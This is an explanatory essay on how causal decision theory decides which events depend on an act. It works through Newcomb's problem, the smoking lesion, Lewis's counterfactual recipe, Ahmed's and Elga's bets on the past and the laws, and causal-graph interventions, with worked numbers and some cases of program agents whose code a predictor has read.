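# Physical causal dependence as the test of what matters to a choice in causal decision theory

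## What causal decision theory counts when it evaluates an act

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should pick the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should pick the act that would be the best news to learn it had done. The two theories agree about most everyday choices, since an act is usually good news because it has good effects. They disagree when an act correlates with a state of the world that it does not cause. A causal decision theorist then has to say which events depend on the act, where "act" means a physical event, such as a hand closing on a box. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, states the rule as deciding by "the counterfactual consequences of your physical act".

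### Expected utility and the two rules

Both theories rank acts by expected utility, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The theories disagree about which credences to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass his exam and also if he is going to fail, so it is wasted either way. He mistakenly treats passing as equally likely whether or not he studies. Studying makes passing more likely, so the weights have to vary with the act.

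The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* gives numbers for such a case. The student is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he does not. If he spends dull evenings studying, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If he spends the evenings having fun instead, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study.

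EDT takes the weights to be ordinary conditional probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here A is an act and S ranges over a set of states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. u(A & S) is the utility of doing A when the state is S, and Σ sums the products over all the states. P(S | A) is the credence the agent would have in S on learning that it had done A. In probability theory, this equals P(S & A) divided by P(A), which is defined only if the agent gives A a probability above zero.

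Conditional probability measures evidence, though, and evidence need not run along causal lines. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, yet the earlier toss has no influence on the later one. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers, Volume II*, gives a rule that keeps evidence of this sort out of the weights. His formula, first published in 1981, is

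U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

Each K is what Lewis calls a dependency hypothesis, a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. P(K) is the agent's credence in K, and V(A & K) is the value of doing A if K is true.

Lewis's example is a cat named Bruce, whom he can brush, stroke or leave alone, and who may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. A dependency hypothesis assigns one of the three responses to each of the three acts, so there are twenty-seven hypotheses. Under some of them Lewis fully controls the purring, and under another Bruce stays silent whatever Lewis does. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis thought a hypothesis often settles only the chances of outcomes, in which case V(A & K) is itself an average over what might happen.

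Lewis's formula weights each hypothesis K by its unconditional probability, P(K). Although an agent can influence whether the cat purrs, it cannot influence whether the cat is the sort that purrs when stroked, and Lewis holds that no rational agent could doubt this. Doing A may still be evidence about which hypothesis is true, but his formula does not count that evidence for or against A.

In the student's case, the change makes no difference. Suppose he gives credence 0.2 to passing whatever he does, 0.7 to passing only if he studies, and 0.1 to failing whatever he does. Studying scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. Conditional probabilities gave the same figures, because the whole correlation between studying and passing in this case comes from the effect of studying on whether he passes.

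### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that separates the two rules, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice, put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to one-box, and then left. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of the predictor's past forecasts were correct. The agent knows all of this except what the opaque box contains.

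| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar count as one unit of utility, and let the predictor be 99% accurate about agents of either kind. For EDT, one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the box is full, and two-boxing makes it 99% likely that it is empty:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
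- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one box, by a margin of $979,000.

For CDT the relevant dependency hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whichever act the agent performs, and that it is empty whichever act the agent performs. Write q for the agent's credence that it is full:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

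Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing whatever q is. An agent that initially sets q at 2/3, because two in three people one-box, expects about $667,667 from taking both boxes and $666,667 from taking one. If it becomes convinced that the predictor foresaw its two-boxing and lowers q to 0.01, it expects $11,000 from taking both and $10,000 from taking one. The predictor's accuracy changes how much money the agent expects but not how it ranks the acts.

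Lewis argues that the prediction must be causally independent of the agent's choice, and that making it in advance is only one good way to ensure this. The predictor could make the forecast during or after the choice without changing the problem, as long as the agent had no effect on the forecast.

Philosophers have not settled which act is rational. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

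### The smoking lesion and common causes

A medical case illustrates why many people distrust correlation as a guide to action. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is correlated with a fatal lung cancer in an imaginary population, but only because an arterial lesion causes both. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them develop the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. It values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of the cancer at $1,000,000.

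The lesion is a common cause, an earlier event that produces two later ones and so correlates them, though neither affects the other. Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians call this pattern confounding. Suppose that 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of non-smokers do. The chance of cancer is then 79.4% given smoking and 20.6% given abstinence. EDT therefore values smoking at $207,000 and abstinence at $794,000, and recommends abstinence even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. CDT holds the credence in cancer fixed across the two acts, so smoking comes out $1,000 ahead.

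Very little correlation is enough to produce this result. Lewis considers any agent who can take a small good worth g and who may also suffer a great evil worth −e, over which it has no control. EDT tells the agent to decline the good whenever

P(evil | take the good) − P(evil | decline it) > g/e

In the smoking case g/e is 1/1,000, so a gap of slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. The same inequality applies to Newcomb's problem, where the evil is missing the million, and EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The disagreement therefore doesn't require a near-infallible predictor. Lewis thinks such cases refute EDT. He summarizes its guiding thought as "You make the news, so make the news you like best", and replies that declining the good spares the agent bad news but does nothing to prevent the evil.

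Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence, which holds that once an agent knows whether the common cause is present, its act carries no further information about the other effect. The cause "screens off" the sign, so P(E | C & S) = P(E | C), where C is the cause, E the effect the agent cares about, and S the sign. If the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent that notices its craving already has the evidence that smoking would provide. Ellery Eells applied this to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. He argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes if the agent knows its own beliefs and desires. Lewis objects that some agents cannot tell what they believe and want until they act, and that a theory of rational choice should apply to them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports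 a further limit, from work by Simon Huttegger: EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

Sjölander describes the smoking lesion as relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's problem as far more controversial, even though the two have the same payoff table and each theory gives the same advice in both. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) tries to find the source of this difference through a series of cases: a lesion that affects the desire to smoke, a lesion that affects the agent's decision rule, a Newcomb predictor that makes the same prediction about everyone, and the standard Newcomb problem. Everyone seems to accept CDT's advice in the first case, so anyone who rejects it in the last can be asked at which case they changed their mind. The paper recommends arguing about the lesion that affects the decision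 rule, which is simpler than either predictor case. This is useful because a predictor can also get its information from the decision rule.

### A predictor that has read the source code

Nothing so far explains the 99%. Suppose the agent is a program, and its source code, the physical record of that program, existed before anyone filled the boxes. The predictor obtained a copy and worked out from it which act the agent would choose. If the agent is human, the predictor could use a brain scanner, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) offers as one way to analyse the agent in advance.

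The agent may know that the predictor has its code without knowing what the predictor learned from it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes an agent facing an opponent with identical source code. The agent knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both of them, but it can find out what the policy does only by deciding. It knows the common cause of both choices but not what that cause will produce, so its own choice still gives it new information. This kind of gap in self-knowledge is a problem for the tickle defence.

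The new detail raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Which physical events depend causally on the act? And should the predictor's access to the code change the choice?

Physical causal dependence holds between two events when changing one of them, by itself, would change the other or its chance. The cash the agent carries away depends on what its hand does. The calculations above used the assumption that the contents of the opaque box do not. They needed an assumption because Lewis's formula takes dependency hypotheses as an input, and writing those down requires deciding what could depend on the act. The formula gives no way to check that decision against the physical facts about copies, scanners and analysts.

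Whether the predictor's access to the agent's code should change the choice is a separate question, because a fact can bear on a choice without being an effect of it. On CDT, a prediction that does not depend on the act can matter only through the agent's beliefs about which dependency hypothesis is true. Those beliefs make no difference in the plain Newcomb problem, where taking both boxes yields more money on either hypothesis, but they do in other problems. Yudkowsky adds a 50% tax on the winnings and lets the agent pay $900 to avoid it when choosing its boxes. An agent that assigns a probability q of 2/3 to the opaque box being full will pay. If the predictor has read the agent's code and almost never errs, the agent will find the opaque box empty and leave with $100, when it could have had $500 by not paying. The exemption is not worth $900 if q is below 0.0008, so an agent that took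 the predictor's access into account could refuse to pay, and would still take both boxes.

In EDT, the predictor's access to the agent's code matters only to the extent that it makes the act good evidence about what is in the box. EDT would recommend the same choice whether the predictor reached 99% accuracy by reading handwriting or by reading code.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third position, functional decision theory (FDT), on which a rational agent picks the best output for its decision procedure, wherever that procedure is computed. Their agent smokes in the lesion case and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. They explain the difference by how the correlation arises, since the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about its behaviour, and a lesion does not. How the predictor achieves its accuracy therefore matters for FDT, and *When to take one box, when to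 take two* observes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have in mind a method very different from sorting people into categories.

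## Deciding dependence by asking what would have happened otherwise

Lewis's formula starts from a list of dependency hypotheses, which causal decision theorists usually state using counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. On the counterfactual test, an event depends causally on an act if the event happened and would not have happened had the agent acted differently. If the laws of nature are probabilistic, it is enough that the event's probability would have been different. The test gives clear answers about most choices, but it is harder to apply if the past and the laws together determine what the agent does, because a different act would then require a different past or different laws.

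### Counterfactuals as weights

Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the test into a decision rule in 1978. Their rule weights each outcome by the agent's credence that it would result from the act:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O)

Here A □→ O abbreviates "if the agent did A, O would result", and u(O) is the utility of the outcome O. EDT uses P(O | A) instead of P(A □→ O). *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) illustrates the difference with a watch. Owning a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, so P(rich | Rolex) is higher than P(rich). But getting a Rolex costs a lot of money, so P(Rolex □→ rich) is lower than P(rich).

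Lewis's dependency hypotheses fit the same pattern. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) treats each hypothesis as a set of counterfactuals, one for each act. Under both hypotheses considered for Newcomb's problem, the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. A third hypothesis is conceivable, under which the agent would get $1,000,000 if it took one box and $1,000 if it took both. An agent that gave this hypothesis enough credence would take one box on causal grounds. CDT recommends taking both boxes only because the agent gives the third hypothesis no credence, and the counterfactual test has to justify that.

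### Lewis's recipe

Lewis set out his method for evaluating counterfactuals in the 1979 essay *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. He considers possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, and ranks them by their similarity to the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the most similar worlds where A does. For an ordinary act in a deterministic world, this amounts to three steps:

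1. Keep history exactly as it was until shortly before the act.
2. Allow a small departure from the actual laws, just large enough to produce a different act. A few neurons might fire that did not in fact fire.
3. Run the laws forward from there without further exceptions.

Lewis calls the departure a small miracle. It breaks the laws of the actual world, not those of the world in which it occurs.

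The steps follow from how Lewis ranks similarities. He gives the most weight to avoiding large, widespread violations of law, then to matching particular facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then to avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. One small miracle just before the act therefore allows an exact match with all earlier history. No similarly small miracle would restore the match afterwards, because an act leaves traces in light, sound, heat and memory, and removing them all would take violations over a wide region. This is why, on Lewis's account, the future but not the past depends on what we do now.

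In a backtracking counterfactual, a different present implies a different past. An example is "If I took only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there," which keeps the predictor's accuracy fixed and changes the prediction to match the choice. CDT excludes such reasoning because it would count any reliable sign of an outcome as a means to it. A smoker could argue in the same way that if he abstained, he would never have had the lesion, and CDT would then recommend abstaining, as EDT does.

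Backtracking can be hard to spot. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, describes two Christmas gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle who sees the future has told you that the gift you choose for the sticker contains the toy. The sticker has no influence on what is inside the gifts, so Gallow rejects the tempting inference that if you put it on your sister's gift, the oracle would still have said this and your sister would have received the toy. The oracle spoke before you chose, but the statement was an effect of where the sticker would go, so keeping it fixed gives the wrong answer. Lewis's first step is therefore safe only where the past contains no effects of the act.

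### The boxes, the notes and the money

Suppose the predictor writes "both boxes" in its notes in the morning and leaves the opaque box empty. At noon the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. To find out what depends on this act using Lewis's recipe, we keep the morning as it was and imagine that a small miracle in the agent's brain just before noon leads the agent to take only the opaque box.

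| | What happened | If the agent had taken only the opaque box | Depends on the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's notes | "Both boxes" | "Both boxes" | No |
| Contents of the opaque box before the choice | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Money received | $1,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Video of the choice | Shows two boxes | Shows one box | Yes |
| Whether the prediction was correct | Correct | Wrong | Yes |

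The last row is easy to confuse with the first. The agent could have made the prediction wrong, but it could not have changed what the predictor wrote. If the box had been full and the agent had taken only that box, the same steps would show that taking both would have yielded $1,001,000. So the recipe supports the two dependency hypotheses that CDT uses and rules out the one on which the million depends on the choice.

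Lewis doesn't say exactly how long before the act the miracle should happen. The timing makes no difference for a prediction made in the morning, but a predictor that scanned the agent's brain half a second before the hand moved would be a harder case. If the miracle came before the scan, it would be a common cause of the scan result and the act. The scan result would then count as depending on the act under the test, even though the hand had no effect on it.

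### Betting on the past

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at every other time. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, explains that this is a problem for a CDT based on counterfactuals because, if the agent had chosen differently, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, describes the problem as a conflict between holding the past fixed and holding the laws fixed. An agent has no causal control over either, so it should hold both fixed when it compares its options, but under determinism it cannot.

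Lewis's recipe holds the past fixed but not the laws. This seems to give the wrong answer in Betting on the Past, a case Arif Ahmed published in 2014. An agent that is certain of determinism must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause the agent to take bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

P concerns the past, so the agent's choice has no effect on it. Write p for the agent's credence in P:

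- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than bet 2 for every value of p, so CDT recommends it. But if the agent takes bet 1, the past did not cause it to take bet 2, so P is false and the agent is certain to lose $1. If it takes bet 2 instead, it is certain to win $1.

A causal decision theorist can defend taking bet 1 the way they defend taking both boxes. An agent that takes bet 1 and loses a dollar can say that if it had taken bet 2, P would still have been false and it would have lost ten dollars. In a later post, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz sides with CDT about a similar bet and doesn't consider it a serious challenge. Sandgren and Williamson disagree, because bet 1 could do better than bet 2 only if the past or the laws were different.

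### Betting on the laws

Schwarz considers a bet on the laws themselves more serious. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) gives a version in which D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. The agent can raise its hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D, and it cares only about giving the right answer. It thinks D is more likely true than false, so surely it should raise its hand.

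Lewis's recipe leads to the opposite advice. Suppose the agent's credence in D is 0.99, its credence that it will raise its hand is 0.5, and it treats the two as independent. There are three possibilities:

- D is true and the agent raises its hand (0.495). Keeping the hand down would have taken a small miracle, which would have made D false, so either answer would have been right.
- D is true and the agent keeps its hand down (0.495). Raising it would have taken a small miracle, so either answer would have been wrong.
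- D is false (0.01). It would have been false whatever the agent did, so only denial would have been right.

Affirming D therefore has an expected score of 0.495, and denying it has 0.505. The gap equals the agent's credence that D is false, so denying D scores higher as long as the agent has any doubt about it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe this as a bias in CDT against endorsing deterministic propositions, since an agent who follows CDT will deny Newtonian physics however confident they are that it is true.

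One remedy is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, reject Lewis's miracles and accept that if you had blinked a moment ago, the distant past would have been different. The agent can then affirm D, because D would have been true whatever it did.

Elga pairs the bet with a second problem to show what this remedy costs. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. The agent now values the truth of H at M and keeping its hand down at T, where M is much larger than T. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with H in the role of the full box:

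| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

The agent cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so the usual argument for taking both boxes implies that it should keep its hand down. But if the past varies with the act, the agent can reason that raising its hand would probably make H true, and that this is worth far more than T.

### Elga's proof

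Elga's proof covers every decision theory that evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging over what might follow, so the conflict doesn't come from any particular theory of counterfactuals. EDT, Gibbard and Harper's rule, and Lewis's formula all work this way, and differ only in how supposing an act changes the agent's credences.

Write P_R for the agent's credences on the supposition that it raises its hand, and P_N for its credences on the supposition that it does not. The argument can be put in four lines:

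1. For affirming D to be the better bet on the laws, P_R(D) must be greater than P_N(not D).
2. In the second problem, raising the hand is worth M × P_R(H), and keeping it down is worth M × P_N(H) + T. For keeping it down to win however large M is compared with T, P_R(H) must be no greater than P_N(H).
3. If the agent raises its hand and D is true, H must be true as well, so P_R(D) is no greater than P_R(H).
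4. If the agent keeps its hand down and H is true, D must be false, so P_N(H) is no greater than P_N(not D).

Lines 2 to 4 form a chain:

P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H) ≤ P_N(not D)

This contradicts line 1. A causal decision theorist therefore has to give up affirming D, give up the two-boxer's answer in the second problem, or stop evaluating acts by supposition in this way. Elga, a causal decision theorist, thinks each option is viable but has its own difficulties.

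### Fusco's reply

Fusco objects that Elga's proof uses the same credences in both problems. An agent may start both problems with the same credences, but learning what is at stake can change what it expects to do, and so what it thinks the laws predict. Its credences in the two problems may therefore differ by the time it acts.

She illustrates this with an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. In one problem, an accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted the agent would leave. The agent starts out 75% confident of staying, so staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and leaving is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As the agent settles on staying, it becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, which strengthens the case for staying.

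In the other problem, a predictor has paid $20 into the agent's bank account if it foresaw that the agent would stay, and the agent can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, and leaving is $5 better whatever the predictor did. The agent sets off for Secaucus and becomes steadily surer that its account is empty. The agent starts both problems with the same credences, but it stays in one and leaves in the other, and its final credences differ.

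Fusco argues that Elga's agent can do the same. When it bets on the laws, it becomes confident that it will raise its hand and that the laws predict this. In the Newcomb problem it becomes confident of the reverse. If it faces both problems at once, their payoffs are added together, and keeping the hand down is better in every case only if T exceeds the prize for the bet on the laws. Otherwise, CDT's commitment to taking both boxes does not settle what the agent should do.

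The reply shows that the two choices can come from one set of starting credences, but the bet on the laws remains a difficulty on its own. Fusco accepts that when an agent supposes an act, its credence should not change in anything it is certain the act cannot influence. If this covers H, then P_R(H) equals P_N(H) at every stage of deliberation, so the chain of inequalities holds again and affirming D could never score higher than denying it, however the agent's credences had shifted. To affirm D in that problem, the agent would have to let H vary with its act, although H is about 1900. Fusco says that her approach does not commit her to claiming that either the past or the laws would have been different, but this leaves open how the agent should suppose the act.

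### Leaving out outcomes that the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's counterfactuals but deny that an agent should act on all of them. In their selective causal decision theory, the agent first sets aside any combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that it knows would violate the laws. It then adjusts its credences in the remaining hypotheses separately for each act and calculates expected utility as usual.

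In Betting on the Past, this removes the outcomes where the agent takes bet 1 and P is true, or takes bet 2 and P is false. The remaining outcomes are losing $1 on bet 1 and winning $1 on bet 2, so the agent takes bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent doesn't know that any outcome would break the laws of nature, so no outcomes are removed and the agent takes both boxes.

This looks like EDT's reasoning, since the agent ignores outcomes that its act would rule out. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the agent ignores these outcomes because trying to bring them about would be futile, regardless of what the act is evidence for. Elga notes that they don't intend the method alone to handle the bet on the laws. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that the method avoids Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it recommends two-boxing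 in every Newcomb problem.

James Joyce has defended CDT by denying that bets like Ahmed's are real decisions, because each state in the table leaves only one act possible. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which the past is in one of three states:

| | P (determines act 2) | Q (determines act 1) | R (determines act 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| Act 2 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

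They would advise someone practically certain of Q to choose act 2, and someone practically certain of R to choose act 1. If that advice is sound, there is something to decide even though every state determines the act.

### CDT or the theory of supposition?

Gallow argues that some apparent counterexamples to CDT are really problems for theories of subjunctive supposition (reasoning about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way). CDT combines an agent's credences and desires with an account of what each act would bring about, but it does not include that account. A mistaken account can produce bad advice even if the decision rule is sound.

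Gallow's examples involve oracles. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and an oracle has told you that the coin will land tails. To work out what would happen if you bet, Lewis's version of CDT uses the objective chances given that you bet. This makes the bet worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so the theory recommends it although you know you will lose. Gallow would instead hold fixed every fact that is causally independent of the choice, including facts about the future. Your bet doesn't affect how the coin lands, so it would still land tails, and betting is worth −$50.

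Williamson and Sandgren similarly blame the standard method of assessing counterfactuals for the problem with the bet on the laws. But Gallow's rule cannot repair this case as it stands. Both H and D are causally independent of the agent's act. If supposing an act left the credence in both unchanged, the chain of inequalities would reduce to P(D) ≤ P(H) ≤ 1 − P(D). Elga points out that this is impossible when the agent thinks D more likely true than false. So no ordinary supposition can hold fixed everything the agent cannot influence.

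Schwarz, and later Williamson and Sandgren, have explored using impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same and the agent still acts differently. This would satisfy both demands, but it requires reasoning about contradictory situations. So the problem may well lie in the theory of supposition, but CDT needs such a theory, and the standard ones cannot give the expected answer in both of Elga's cases.

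### When the past contains the agent's code

Ahmed's and Elga's cases can seem remote because nobody knows the state of the universe in 1900 in enough detail to bet on it. If the agent is a program, its stored code can take the place of that past state. Let P be the proposition that this code makes the agent take bet 2, and suppose the code ignores random input and the hardware is very reliable. CDT still values bet 1 at $9 more than bet 2, since the agent cannot change what is already stored. An agent that follows CDT will therefore take bet 1 and lose a dollar almost every time.

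Under Lewis's recipe, if an agent runs a computer program, neither its code nor a prediction made from that code depends on its act. The recipe holds fixed the program file, every copy of it, and anything people learned from reading them. It puts the small miracle in the hardware at the moment of choice, where a single bit might flip so that the machine produces a different output. The agent therefore performs the alternative act through a malfunction, not by running its program correctly.

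If the laws stay fixed instead, something in the past has to be different, and whether the contents of the opaque box depend on the act depends on what that difference is. A slight change in the path of a cosmic ray might flip the bit without changing the file or the prediction. The contents of the box would then be independent of the act, as they are for Lewis. Alternatively, the programmer might have written different code, and the predictor would have read it and filled the box differently. An agent that used this second kind of counterfactual would take one box. Keeping the laws fixed does not by itself determine which of these pasts to use, so this approach also needs a rule about which differences in the past are smallest.

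Under selective causal decision theory, the agent's choice can depend on how confident it is in its hardware. Suppose the agent is certain that the predictor worked out its act from the agent's code and that the machine will run the code correctly. Taking both boxes when the opaque box is full would then violate the laws, and so would taking one box when it is empty. The theory excludes those outcomes, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Now suppose the agent gives some credence to a hardware fault, as it reasonably would. If excluding an outcome requires certainty, all four outcomes count, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. If high confidence is enough, the agent may still take one box. Sandgren and Williamson leave open which standard is right.

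## Locating the act in a causal model and intervening on it

Lewis's recipe runs into trouble under determinism, because a different act would require either a different past or different laws. Another test for dependence starts from a causal model. The modeller represents the act as one variable, sets that variable to a new value, and works out what else changes. The calculation is precise once the model exists, but it is less clear whether an agent's own choice changes the act in the way the modeller assumes, or which part of a physical agent the variable represents.

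### Causal graphs and the do-operator

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first variable directly influences the second. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable causes itself.

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, borrows an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who devised much of this method. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals to two executioners, X and Y. Each fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. In the causal graph, arrows run from the court to the captain, from the captain to each executioner, and from each executioner to the prisoner's death.

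A bystander who sees X fire can infer that the captain signalled and that Y fired too. Suppose instead that the court gave no order and someone bribes X to shoot. The prisoner dies, but the captain has not signalled and Y has not fired. Pearl's do-operator is a notation for changes like the bribe. Working out the effects of do(X = fires) takes three steps:

1. Delete every arrow into X.
2. Set X to "fires".
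3. Recompute everything downstream of X, and leave the rest of the graph as it was.

If the graph includes probabilities, the probability of any complete set of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

Setting one variable, Vⱼ, to the value b removes its factor from the product:

P(the other variables | do(Vⱼ = b)) = Π P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), for every i except j

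The operator do(Vⱼ := b) sets Vⱼ to b wherever it appears as a parent of another variable. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) points out that the operator has no meaning without a specified causal graph. Two variables can show the same correlation whether one causes the other or a third causes both, but setting one of them has different effects in each case.

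On this approach, CDT ranks acts by E[U | do(A = a)], the expected utility when the modeller sets the act A to a. EDT ranks them by E[U | A = a], the expected utility given the observation that A = a.

### Newcomb's problem as a graph

Three variables are enough to represent the predictor's success: the agent's disposition to take one box or two, its act, and the prediction. Arrows run from the disposition to the act and from the disposition to the prediction. No arrow joins the act and the prediction, since changing one would not change the other. The payoff depends on both the act and the prediction.

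Suppose agents are split evenly between the two dispositions, the predictor always reads the disposition correctly, and agents act on their disposition 99% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens when do(A = two boxes) removes the arrow from the disposition to the act.

| Disposition | Act | Prediction | Probability as observed | Probability under do(A = two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
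| One box | One box | One box | 0.495 | 0 |
| One box | Two boxes | One box | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes | One box | Two boxes | 0.005 | 0 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | 0.495 | 0.5 |

Of the agents who take two boxes in the ordinary way, only 0.005/0.5 = 1% find the opaque box full. Under do(A = two boxes) the figure is 50%, and it is also 50% under do(A = one box). The expected payoffs are:

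- E[U | do(A = one box)] = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- E[U | do(A = two boxes)] = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

CDT again prefers two boxes by $1,000. EDT conditions on the observed column and, as before, assigns an expected value of $990,000 to taking one box and $11,000 to taking two. Everitt and colleagues explain the difference using a hidden state s, which here is the disposition. EDT weights each hidden state by P(s | a), while CDT weights it by P(s). CDT's formula is then Σ P(s) × E[U | s, a], which has the same form as Lewis's, with s in place of the dependency hypothesis K.

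Cutting the arrow serves the same purpose as Lewis's small miracle. Lewis could not have relied on a causal graph, because he wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals and so had to rank possible worlds without mentioning causes. Stern describes later writers, including Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, who gave up that aim and use causal facts to evaluate counterfactuals. Their method leaves no interval between the miracle and the act in which a brain scan could occur. Suppose a scanner reads the agent's brain half a second before the hand moves. Setting the act changes the scan result if the act's node is the brain event that the scanner reads, but not if the node is the hand movement.

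Elga's cases remain difficult. Suppose a modeller draws arrows from H, which describes the world in 1900, and D, the proposition that the deterministic laws hold, to the raising of the hand. Setting the hand to stay down leaves the credences in H and D unchanged. The new distribution gives some probability to H and D both being true while the hand stays down, which is logically impossible. The modeller has to accept impossible worlds or avoid putting both H and D in the same graph.

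### What an intervention must be independent of

A graph with an arrow deleted describes the world only if some possible cause could change the act without also changing the payoffs by another route. Such a cause is called exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the system in the graph.

Stern represents an intervention with an extra variable, I, which affects the act directly and can affect other variables in the graph only through the act. I has one value for each act it can force, and an idle value that leaves the act to its usual causes. He also assumes the Causal Markov Condition, on which every variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its parents. I is therefore uncorrelated with the agent's disposition, because the two are separate causes of the act, and separate causes of one effect are uncorrelated as long as nobody conditions on the effect. So learning that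 an intervention has made the agent take two boxes is no evidence about the prediction.

His example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. She knows that people with yellowish skin are more likely to be fatigued, because iron deficiency causes both. Her wish to look like a zombie has nothing to do with her iron levels, so colouring her skin gives her no reason to expect fatigue.

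*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains how someone could in principle measure the probabilities that CDT needs. An experimenter finds agents similar enough to the decision-maker, puts them in the same situation, randomly assigns each an act, and records what they observe and earn. The experiment works only if the assignment comes from outside the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen it. For EDT, it would be enough to watch such agents choose.

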